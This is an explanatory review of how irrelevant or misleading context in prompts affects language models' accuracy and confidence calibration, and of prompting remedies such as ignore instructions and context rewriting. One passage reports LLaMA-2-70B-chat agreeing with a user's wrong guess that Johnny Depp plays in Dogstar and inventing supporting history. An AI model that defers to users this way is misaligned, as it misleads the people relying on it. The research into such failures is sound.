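# Prompting remedies for distracting context and whether they restore the calibration of language models

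## What are distractor context, confidence and calibration?

A large language model generates its answer by continuing a text called the prompt. Besides the question, the prompt often contains search results, earlier messages or background that a user has pasted in. Distractor context is any part of the prompt that is not needed to answer the question and can lead the model to a wrong answer.

*System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) gives a small example. The question asks in which city Sam Liccardo, a mayor of San Jose, was born. Four sentences about Sunnyvale, another Californian city, come before it. They describe the city's parks, its location near the mountains and the many notable people who come from there, but they don't mention Liccardo. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat all answered Sunnyvale, but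 Liccardo was born in Saratoga. When the question followed a couple of equally uninformative sentences about Saratoga, all three models answered correctly, but probably only because the context mentioned that city.

None of these answers is hedged. Weston and Sukhbaatar did not ask the models how sure they were, so the example has no confidence figures, but a reader could not tell from the replies alone which city was right. A remedy could fix the answer without fixing the confidence that comes with it, or the reverse.

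Three remedies change the prompt without retraining the model. An ignore instruction tells the model that it may or should disregard irrelevant information. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GSM-IC, a test set it introduced of school arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added to each. Demonstrations are solved examples placed before the real question. If the examples contain distractors, their solutions show the model how to ignore them. Context rewriting calls a model twice, first to remove the irrelevant parts of the context and then to answer from the result. Weston and Sukhbaatar's System 2 Attention (S2A) is one such method. The natural comparison for all three remedies is the clean prompt, which is the same question without the distractor.

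### Kinds of distractor

The Sunnyvale sentences are irrelevant text in the strict sense that they have no bearing on the question, so the model should ideally answer as it would without them. Irrelevant text can also cause errors even when it doesn't name an answer. In a GSM-IC problem about how much candy Mary has, the added sentence is that Max has 1000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat included the books in its equation and answered 328 pieces of candy instead of the correct 25.

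Unlike the mention of Sunnyvale, a user's opinion bears on the question and is sometimes correct, so removing it can discard useful information. Weston and Sukhbaatar also used trivia questions with a user's opinion attached. One question was which American actor plays in the band Dogstar, and the user guessed Johnny Depp. LLaMA-2-70B-chat agreed and gave a history of Depp's years in the band, though the actor is Keanu Reeves. When the user suggested the right answer, the model's accuracy rose above its accuracy on the clean prompt.

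Counterfactual passages look like evidence for a specific wrong answer. They matter most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches passages and places them in the prompt. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence in RAG, sorts passages into four groups: gold passages that support the right answer, counterfactual ones, relevant ones that share the topic but do not settle the question, and irrelevant ones with no overlap in meaning. It also sets out how a model should treat each group. The model should ignore irrelevant passages, so that its answer and confidence are the same as they would be without them. When given counterfactual passages, it should rely on what it learned in training, on the grounds that it cannot reliably check which outside source is true.

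The rule for irrelevant passages is hard to dispute, but the rule for conflict is more debatable. People add retrieval to a model because its training is incomplete or out of date, so a passage that contradicts the model may be the correct one.

Relevant and irrelevant context can be hard to separate. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) compared the effects of placing related, irrelevant and random text before simple factual prompts. Irrelevant and random text slightly lowered the score of the correct word in all but one of the models tested. Related text could help, even when it did not contain the answer. When Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, its top predictions were "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about Russian in Russia before the prompt changed the prediction to "Spanish". A remedy that deletes everything not strictly needed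 would remove that helpful sentence.

Studies in this field mix these kinds freely. Weston and Sukhbaatar report results on opinions and irrelevant sentences under one method, although they worded the rewriting prompt differently for each. A result on one kind is weak evidence about the other. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) uses "distractor" in another sense, for the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Adding those options, together with the right answer, raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 35% to 73%, but this result doesn't show how stray text affects a model.

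### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate for the next token. The oldest way to measure its confidence in an answer is to use the probability of the answer's tokens. For a multiple-choice question, this means taking the probabilities of the option letters and rescaling them to add up to one. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but found that once a model has reasoned in writing and stated that the answer should be C, it gives the final C a probability close to one, however poor the reasoning was.

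Weston and Sukhbaatar explain the Sunnyvale error by arguing that a word becomes more probable as output simply because it appears in the prompt. If they are right, the effect that produces the wrong answer also raises its token probability. This is untested, because they scored the answers but did not measure the probabilities.

Verbalized confidence is the number a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. In an example from Chhikara, a model named Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno. Verbalized confidence requires only text, so it works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are unavailable. However, it can change with the wording of the request. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept a set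 of answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning. The rewording alone moved the confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

The confidence that small models state may give almost no information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. But Michael and colleagues found that for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, stated confidence matched the share of right answers about as well as token probability did, and often slightly better, so neither source is better in general.

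P(True) is halfway between the two. The experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Kadavath and colleagues found this measure fairly well calibrated for large models on many single-turn tasks. Meyer and colleagues instead had models state the probability as text in a second call. DeepSeek Flash then gave an average of 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. The confidence it had stated along with those answers was close to their actual accuracy.

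The last source is agreement among repeated samples, which is measured by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the decoding, and counting how often the answer comes back. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question and found agreement the weakest signal they tested for telling right answers from wrong ones. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight came back in all three extra samples. A model that has a fact wrong can give the same wrong answer every time. Distractors could in principle cause the same problem, because the Sunnyvale sentences are in the prompt for every sample.

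### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with the share of answers that are right: among all answers given at 80%, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of departure from this is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, commonly ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

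$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers and |B_m| is the number in bin m. A value of zero means perfect calibration. For example, 100 answers might fall into two groups.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0 |

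The ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 18 of the 20 answers at 60% had been right. With two bins the ECE is 0.22, but with one bin the underconfident group's error offsets part of the overconfident group's, and the ECE drops to 0.10. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, which is why Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy.

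The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the 100 answers in the table it is 0.23, and most of that comes from the 20 wrong answers at 95%. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer it because it is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually holds. However, the Brier score also depends on things other than calibration, such as accuracy. In their test Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 0.103, although Claude had lower ECE and Gemini had more right answers (83% against 76%).

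Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 480 pairs, the wrong answer does in 240, and 1,296 are ties. AUROC is therefore (480 + 648) / 2,016, or about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

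If every 95% in the table were lowered to 75%, ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score would improve to about 0.20, but AUROC would stay at 0.56 because the order of the answers would not change. The confidence would be hardly more useful for deciding which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A fall in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a remedy against distractors has repaired the model's confidence.

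### How well calibrated current models are

On easy factual questions with nothing distracting in the prompt, verbalized confidence can be quite good. Meyer and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 a set of 99 trivia questions from TriviaQA and found ECE of 0.03 and 0.05, with AUROC of 0.96 and 0.94. The models made only nine and eight errors, so the AUROC figures depend on very few wrong answers. Meyer and colleagues also had to correct the answer key by hand, because several confident, correct answers had been counted as errors, which made both models look worse calibrated than they were.

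Some models appear less well calibrated on questions about documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six commercial models 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each, and in one condition supplied only the documents that held the answer. In that condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or above, averaging 98.5%, but 83% were correct. Its ECE was therefore about 0.16, the same as in the worked example. The ECE for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is about 0.05, based on the four confidence groups that Sánchez reports. Grading errors may explain some of Sol's gap, because a later inspection found that the grader had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

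Models differ more in calibration when the questions are deliberately hard. Across the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench*, ECE ranged from 0.07 for GPT-5 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 200 questions written to cause errors.

Difficulty seems to drive much of this variation. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six question sets and found average stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on school science. To vary only difficulty, the researchers had the models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Stated confidence was 34% for guesses within one year, when the true chance was about 10%, and 81% for guesses within twenty years, when the true chance was 92%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but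 by less than the true chance did. If that pattern carries over to distractors, which Michael and colleagues did not test, a stray sentence that makes a question harder for the model should lower its accuracy more than its confidence.

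## How does irrelevant context damage confidence, and what would count as repair?

Michael and colleagues' results suggest that distractors should lower a model's confidence somewhat, but irrelevant passages raised it in an experiment by Liu and colleagues.

### The gold passage with and without noise

The questions came from four public sets: 800 each from Natural Questions (real search queries), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from two documents) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions), and 150 two-step questions from Bamboogle. Each question had a gold passage, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote irrelevant, related and counterfactual passages of about the same length. The model under test saw the gold passage either alone or with two noise passages of a single kind. It reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. To test whether passage order mattered,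 Liu and colleagues repeated the noisy conditions with the gold passage first, second and third.

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model. The table gives averages over the four question sets, and the ranges cover the three positions.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | DeepSeek: ECE | DeepSeek: AUROC |
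|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 | 0.116–0.124 | 0.595–0.618 |
| Gold and two related | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 | 0.127–0.137 | 0.585–0.607 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 | 0.462–0.509 | 0.479–0.505 |

The damage from irrelevant passages is fairly clear for Llama. ECE rose by about 0.07, and AUROC fell most of the way to chance level. On each set of 800 questions, where the 95% margin is ±0.035, ECE rose by 0.055 to 0.08 regardless of where the gold passage appeared. Oddly, off-topic passages did slightly more harm than passages on the right topic.

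The evidence for the DeepSeek model is much weaker. Its ECE rose by at most 0.024 on any question set, which is within the margin. Its fall in AUROC comes almost entirely from Bamboogle, where AUROC dropped from 0.750 to 0.489 when the gold passage came last. On the other three sets, AUROC averaged 0.62 with the gold passage alone and between 0.61 and 0.63 with irrelevant passages added. Liu and colleagues report a 15.7% loss of AUROC for this model, but they calculated it from Natural Questions and Bamboogle only, so 150 questions account for most of it. The finding that irrelevant passages damage calibration therefore depends mainly on one model with 8 billion parameters. The study included no large commercial model.

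On the same two question sets, average confidence rose in both models when irrelevant or related passages were added to the gold passage. Liu and colleagues conclude that even useless extra text gives a model false certainty. They may be right, but the noisy prompts also contained three passages instead of one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of more text.

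Token probabilities can show the opposite effect. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added up to ten distractors per question, all hard negatives (passages that resemble useful evidence), and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many candidate tokens. Each answer's score was the average entropy of its ten most uncertain tokens. The score rose steadily with the number of distractors, so by this measure the models became less confident. The two findings are compatible, because the uncertain tokens may be in the reasoning, and a model can have high entropy there and still state 95% confidence at the end. The two findings also involved different kinds of distractors. Testing whether stated confidence and token probabilities actually diverge would require measuring both on the same answers.

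### Contradictory passages and missing evidence

Counterfactual passages did far more harm than irrelevant ones. In one case, Llama was asked which planet Maggie Simpson's alien father comes from. The gold passage gave the answer as Rigel VII, while two counterfactual passages gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama noted that the passages disagreed and chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. Across Natural Questions and Bamboogle, average confidence with counterfactual passages stayed close to its level with the gold passage alone.

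On StrategyQA, Llama's AUROC was only 0.29 when the gold passage came first. This means that in about 70% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher confidence (counting ties as half). StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no, so both counterfactual passages had to support the same wrong answer, outnumbering the gold passage two to one. That may be why the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

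Liu and colleagues also gave Llama three noise passages and no gold passage. Counterfactual passages produced an ECE of 0.777 and an AUROC of 0.416. With three irrelevant passages, ECE was 0.273, far above the 0.093 for the gold passage alone, but AUROC was 0.738, better than with the gold passage. AUROC was likely higher because the model had to answer from memory, and its confidence partly tracked which facts it remembered.

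The right baseline for that last result is a prompt with no passages, rather than the gold passage alone, because removing the irrelevant passages would leave only the question. In a separate comparison, Llama's average ECE without any passages was 0.538, almost twice the figure with three irrelevant ones. This is not proof that irrelevant text can help, because the prompts differed (the version without passages did not ask for step-by-step reasoning) and StrategyQA showed the opposite pattern. But the same passages can look harmful or harmless depending on which clean prompt the experimenter picks.

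### Separating accuracy from confidence

A remedy can lower ECE without changing the model's confidence at all. To see why, let $\bar{c}$ be average confidence over all answers and $a$ the accuracy. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge |\bar{c} - a|$$

The difference between average confidence and accuracy is the weighted sum of the gaps in the bins, with their signs. Overconfident and underconfident bins partly cancel in that sum, but ECE takes each gap as a positive number, so it can't be smaller. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proves the same bound in terms of a model's overconfidence and underconfidence. When every bin is overconfident, nothing cancels and ECE equals the difference exactly. A change in ECE then splits into two parts:

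$$\Delta\mathrm{ECE} = \Delta\bar{c} - \Delta a$$

If an overconfident model gets 20 more answers right out of 100 and its average confidence doesn't change, its ECE falls by 0.20.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, take this a step further by looking at right and wrong answers separately. Suppose average confidence is $\mu_1$ on right answers and $\mu_0$ on wrong ones, and that these habits stay fixed while accuracy changes. As long as every bin is overconfident,

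$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

If a model averages 95% confidence on right answers and 85% on wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers its ECE from 0.31 to 0.13. Its average confidence also rises from 91% to 93%, only because more of its answers are right. Neither change is evidence that the model assigns confidence differently.

Yang and colleagues found that this matters in practice. They made 40 comparisons between stronger and weaker models, or between reasoning modes of the same model, and the difference in ECE correlated with the difference in accuracy at −0.67. When they compared the models again at equal accuracy, the model that had seemed better calibrated often lost its lead, and in some settings the ranking reversed in more than half of the comparisons. They did not compare prompts, but the algebra is the same when one model answers the same questions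 under two prompts.

The noise experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of lost accuracy and changed confidence, because Liu and colleagues plot average confidence for these conditions but not accuracy. With counterfactual passages, confidence barely moved while ECE rose by several tenths, so lost accuracy must be the main cause. With irrelevant passages, lost accuracy and higher confidence may both contribute. Average confidence rose there, whereas lost accuracy alone would normally lower it a little, since wrong answers tend to have somewhat lower confidence than right ones. Unless accuracy went up, the models must have become more confident on at least some kinds of answer.

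### Four conditions for testing a remedy

A fair test asks the same model the same questions under four conditions: the clean prompt, the prompt with the distractor, the prompt with the distractor and the remedy, and the clean prompt with the remedy. The difference between the first two measures the damage. Comparing the third condition with the second shows the improvement, and comparing it with the first shows the damage that remains.

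The fourth condition, a clean prompt with the remedy, is needed because a deployed system usually can't tell which prompts are clean and so will apply the remedy to all of them. Suppose an instruction makes a model subtract 30 points from every confidence it states. On distracted prompts, where the model was 30 points too confident, the instruction would appear to fix the problem completely. On clean prompts, it would make a well-calibrated model severely underconfident, and only the fourth condition would reveal this.

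The request for confidence should have the same wording in all four conditions. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the request alone can shift confidence, so if a remedy also changed the wording, its effect would be mixed with the effect of the rewording.

Testing a remedy also requires enough damage to repair. For Llama with irrelevant passages, full repair means lowering ECE from about 0.163 to 0.093, a change that an experiment with a few thousand questions could detect. For the DeepSeek model, the damage was only between 0.008 and 0.016, so a remedy could appear to restore calibration that had barely been damaged.

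### Three hypothetical remedies

In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions and reports 92% confidence in every answer. It gets 90 right on clean prompts and 60 right with distractors. Remedy A raises the number of right answers to 80 but doesn't change confidence. Remedy B doesn't change the answers but lowers confidence to 62% on all of them. Remedy C also keeps the same answers, but changes confidence to 90% on each right answer and 20% on each wrong one. The last column shows the results for a user who accepts any answer with at least 80% confidence.

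| Condition | Right answers | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Accepted (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 100 (10) |
| Distracted | 60 | 92% | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 100 (40) |
| Remedy A | 80 | 92% | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 100 (20) |
| Remedy B | 60 | 62% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 (0) |
| Remedy C | 60 | 62% | 0.14 | 1 | 0.02 | 60 (0) |

Remedy A cuts ECE by 0.20, entirely by raising accuracy. Yang and colleagues' method for checking this is to reweight one set of answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Here each right answer under remedy A would count as 0.75 and each wrong one as 2, so the 80 right answers would weigh 60 and the 20 wrong ones 40. The weighted ECE is 0.32, the same as before the remedy. Users are better off with remedy A because there are fewer errors, but the confidence figure is no more informative than it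 was.

Remedy B has the same ECE and AUROC as the clean prompt, so it fully restores calibration in the sense those two metrics measure. But like any model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, it gives the reader no way to tell which answers to check.

Remedy C has the worst ECE of the three, although it is the only one that separates right answers from wrong ones. Its average confidence is within 2 points of its accuracy, but the model gives right answers 90% confidence, which is 10 points too low, and wrong answers 20%, which is 20 points too high. If the user reads 90% as certainly right and 20% as certainly wrong, ECE drops to zero. Relabelling cannot make remedy A or B separate right answers from wrong ones, because each gives all its answers the same confidence.

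Real remedies will be less clear-cut than these, but some individual cases resemble remedy C. After fine-tuning for noisy retrieval, Llama still got the question about Maggie's father wrong (its new answer was Xenon Prime), but it stated a confidence of 10%.

What counts as repair therefore depends partly on the remedy's purpose. A remedy must return ECE to its clean level, without making clean prompts worse, to restore calibration in the narrow sense. It must also restore AUROC if confidence is to be useful for catching errors. The clean level can be a low standard, since Llama's AUROC was only 0.684 when it was given only the gold passage.

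### Confidence on the errors that remain

Averages over all answers can also hide how confident the model is in its residual errors, the answers that are still wrong after a remedy. Users most need the confidence figure for these answers.

In another invented case, a model given distractors answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, all at 95% confidence. Of its 40 errors, 20 are also at 95% and 20 are at 55%. A remedy then corrects the 20 errors at 55%, and the model now gives those answers at 95% too. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and ECE falls from 0.27 to 0.15, so a report with only these two figures would describe a success. But AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.5, because the remaining errors have the same confidence as the right answers, and average confidence on wrong answers rises from 75% to 95%.

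In this example, the remedy removed the hesitant errors from the average, and none of the remaining errors became more confident. To tell this kind of selection from a real change in confidence, we have to follow the same questions across conditions. Yang and colleagues do this for pairs of models by comparing confidence only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. In the example, their method would compare the 20 questions that are wrong both before and after the remedy, and would show confidence of 95% both times. In their comparisons of real models, stated confidence was still fairly high on shared errors, and its average on those errors was often close to its average on shared right answers.

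Whether remedies against distractors actually behave like this is a hypothesis. The evidence for it comes from other ways of improving a model's answers, and it mostly concerns agreement among repeated samples, not stated confidence:

- *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared models of different sizes in the Qwen and Llama families. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of errors that came back in sample after sample stayed about the same or rose slightly.
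- Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in otherwise identical models. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to coincide in all ten comparisons.
- *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as judges and found that 60% of their 2,014 errors were highly self-consistent, so current models have plenty of stable errors.

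In the first two cases, the errors that survive an improvement tend to be the stubborn ones, as the hypothesis predicts. In Althoubi's study, token probability predicted correctness when reasoning was off but could predict error when reasoning was on, so a method that catches errors before a change to the system may fail afterwards.

There is also a decent argument against the hypothesis. A larger model's stubborn errors may come from the gaps that remain in its knowledge, but an error caused by a distractor comes from the prompt. If the text about Sunnyvale made a model both wrong and confident, getting the model to disregard that text could fix the confident error as easily as a hesitant one. This might depend on whether a remedy removes the distractor or leaves it in the prompt with advice to ignore it.

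The measurements needed to settle this are simple. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a study of models that take text, images and sound, reports the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. Corrupting all three inputs at once raised that share from 17% to 32% on average across four models, and raised ECE from 0.058 to 0.105. Corrupted input differs from irrelevant text, and the new errors may differ in kind from the old ones, so the comparison still needs matched questions. A similar test of a remedy against distractors would report the number of errors and the model's confidence in each, before and after the remedy is applied. The number matters because a remedy that works well leaves few errors to study. At 90% accuracy, Bamboogle would supply only 15.

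## How much accuracy does an instruction to ignore irrelevant information recover?

On school maths problems, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information recovered at most about a quarter of the accuracy lost to distractors. Shi and colleagues measured this in 2023 on models that OpenAI has since retired. In a later test with retrieved passages, the instruction improved accuracy only marginally. Reasoning models from 2025 still lose a lot of accuracy to irrelevant text.

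### The GSM-IC test set

Shi and colleagues picked 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school maths word problems, that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty take two steps to solve, and the rest take three to seven. The researchers inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each problem. In one problem, Lucy has 65 dollars in the bank, deposits 15 and withdraws 4, and the extra sentence says her mother's monthly rent is 10 dollars. Lucy's balance is still 76 dollars, but the model subtracted the rent and answered 66. It made the same mistake whether it reasoned in prose or wrote a program.

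The extra sentences are built from templates and vary in three ways. The topic can be close to the problem or unrelated to it, the person can be someone connected to a character in the problem ("Lucy's mother") or a stranger, and the number can be similar in size to the problem's own numbers or very different. Each problem has eight templates, ten names and eight numbers, which gives up to 640 variants per problem, and the full set has 58,052. The researchers checked by hand that the extra sentences left the answers unchanged. When a new character made a pronoun in the question ambiguous, they replaced the pronoun with the name it referred to. To save money, they ran their tests on a random sample of 4,000 variants, about 40 per problem.

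They report two scores. Micro accuracy is the share of all variants that the model solves. Macro accuracy is much stricter, because a problem counts only if the model solves every one of its variants:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\text{variants solved}}{\text{all variants}} \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{\text{problems with every variant solved}}{\text{all problems}}$$

Suppose a model is tested on two problems with 40 variants each, and it solves all 40 variants of the first and 39 of the second. Its micro accuracy is 98.75%, but its macro accuracy is 50%. Macro accuracy also depends on how many variants the experimenter tries, since each extra variant is another chance to fail.

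### What the instruction recovered

The instruction, placed at the start of the prompt, told the model to solve grade school maths problems and to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The first part alone made no significant difference, so the gain comes from the second part.

Shi and colleagues combined the instruction with several prompting methods. Chain-of-thought prompting gives the model one worked example with a step-by-step solution. Its zero-shot version replaces the example with a request to think step by step. In least-to-most prompting, the worked example first breaks the problem into smaller questions. Program prompting has the model write Python code, which an interpreter runs.

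In the table, the share recovered is the gain from the instruction divided by the loss from the distractors. For the first row this is (77.8 − 72.4) / (95.0 − 72.4), or 24%. The clean figures are for the 100 original problems without the instruction.

| Model and method | Clean | Distracted | With instruction | Share recovered | Macro accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, chain-of-thought | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 24% | 6%, 15% |
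| code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 19% | 18%, 25% |
| code-davinci-002, program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 8% | 5%, 6% |
| code-davinci-002, zero-shot | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% | 10% | 1%, 1% |
| text-davinci-003, chain-of-thought | 80.0% | 68.4% | 71.3% | 25% | 9%, 12% |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 81.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 9% | 5%, 5% |

The instruction raised micro accuracy in every row, but accuracy stayed far below the clean level. Macro accuracy was even lower. With chain-of-thought and the instruction, code-davinci-002 still failed at least one variant of 85 out of 100 problems, although it could solve nearly all of them without the extra sentence.

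The errors are also concentrated in certain problems. If the model had an independent 72.4% chance of solving each variant, its chance of solving all 40 variants of a problem would be about two in a million, so a macro accuracy of 6% would be practically impossible. Distraction must have almost no effect on some problems, while the model often fails on others. The micro figures therefore carry much less information than figures from 4,000 separate problems would, because they come from 4,000 variants of 100 problems.

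The researchers kept problems that a model had solved, which may exaggerate how much irrelevant information lowers accuracy. Some of those solutions were probably lucky, so even a small, harmless edit to the text might have made the model fail a few of the problems. If harmless edits alone would have lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%, for example, the instruction would have recovered 31% of the remaining loss instead of 24%. A control condition with a neutral change of wording would measure this effect.

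Shi and colleagues scored the models' answers but did not measure their confidence, so the results can't show whether that confidence became a better indicator of which answers were wrong.

### Clean problems, longer prompts and real passages

A remedy should also not reduce accuracy on prompts without irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues report no drop on the original GSM8K problems or on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, which is roughly right. With chain-of-thought prompting, adding the instruction lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3% to 58.8% and raised it on SVAMP from 77.6% to 78.7%. With least-to-most and program prompting, accuracy changed by 0.3 to 1.3 points, mostly upwards. Changes this small and inconsistent look more like noise than a real loss of accuracy.

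With chain-of-thought prompting, the 5.4-point gain on GSM-IC probably comes from better handling of the irrelevant sentence. If the instruction had simply made the model more careful, it should also have helped on clean problems, and it did not. The evidence is weaker for program prompting, where the instruction raised accuracy by 2.3 points on problems with distractors and by 1.3 points on clean GSM8K problems.

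The benefit seems to depend on the rest of the prompt. When the researchers replaced their single worked example with four longer ones, accuracy on clean GSM8K problems rose from 60.3% to 66.3%. But the instruction then added only 1.2 points on both two-step and longer distracted problems, compared with more than 5 points on each group when the prompt had one example. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the longer prompt, copying the pattern of the examples too closely. None of the four examples contained irrelevant information, so they may have weakened the instruction's effect. A developer who adds the instruction to a long prompt may not get the same gain that it gave in a short one.

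The instruction's effect also depended on problem length for text-davinci-003. When the instruction was added to least-to-most prompting, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.5% on two-step problems but fell from 73.6% to 70.9% on longer ones, so overall accuracy barely changed.

GSM-IC is artificial because each distractor was written to distract. For a more natural case, the researchers used the football questions in DROP, a reading test where the answer depends on a few details in a long match report. One question asks for the combined length of the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass, and most of the report is irrelevant to it. As on GSM-IC, the instruction raised accuracy, here by 1.0 to 2.6 points across two models and two prompting methods. The share of the lost accuracy it recovered is unknown because these questions have no version without the irrelevant sentences.

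### The hardest distractors

Irrelevant sentences on the same topic as the problem lower accuracy the most. Without the instruction, code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought solved 80.7% of variants with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% of those with an on-topic one. Names mattered less, with accuracy of 76.6% when the added sentence used a stranger's name and 68.3% when the name overlapped with a character's. The size of the number mattered least, with accuracy of 74.6% for numbers of a very different size and 70.2% for similar ones.

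A model can work an irrelevant sentence into its solution when the sentence is on topic. In one problem, Maria buys an 8-dollar bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs 48 dollars. The irrelevant sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With least-to-most prompting, the model decided that Maria buys soap every ten months and eventually answered 960 dollars. With chain-of-thought prompting, it never used the number ten but still gave a wrong answer, 96 dollars.

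*DAGGER* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Error rates ranged from 46% to 94%, depending on the model, with distractors about related entities, which give quantities for someone or something other than the subject of the question. They were lower, at 24% to 81%, with distractors about an unrelated attribute.

The GSM-IC breakdown by topic and name covers only prompts without the instruction, so it doesn't show which distractors the instruction helps with. The instruction might help mostly with easy ones, such as a sentence about a stranger's shoe size. The rent of Lucy's mother is harder to ignore because the model has to work out that Lucy doesn't pay it.

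### Leaving the model to decide what is irrelevant

The instruction permits the model to ignore irrelevant information but doesn't identify that information. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024) argue in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* that this is why it falls short. The instruction doesn't teach a model how to find the irrelevant sentence, and a model that could already do so reliably would have little need of it.

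Their alternative, I3C, has the model check sentences that may be irrelevant before it solves the problem. The method first splits the problem into conditions, each with at most one quantity. A small language model turns each condition and the question into vectors, and I3C flags any condition whose similarity to the question, or average similarity to the other conditions, is below 0.5. I3C then asks the main model, in a separate query for each flagged condition, whether it is relevant to solving the problem. The final prompt starts with the model's answers and an instruction to take them into account and ignore the irrelevant conditions. If no condition was flagged, I3C uses the plain "feel free to ignore" sentence instead.

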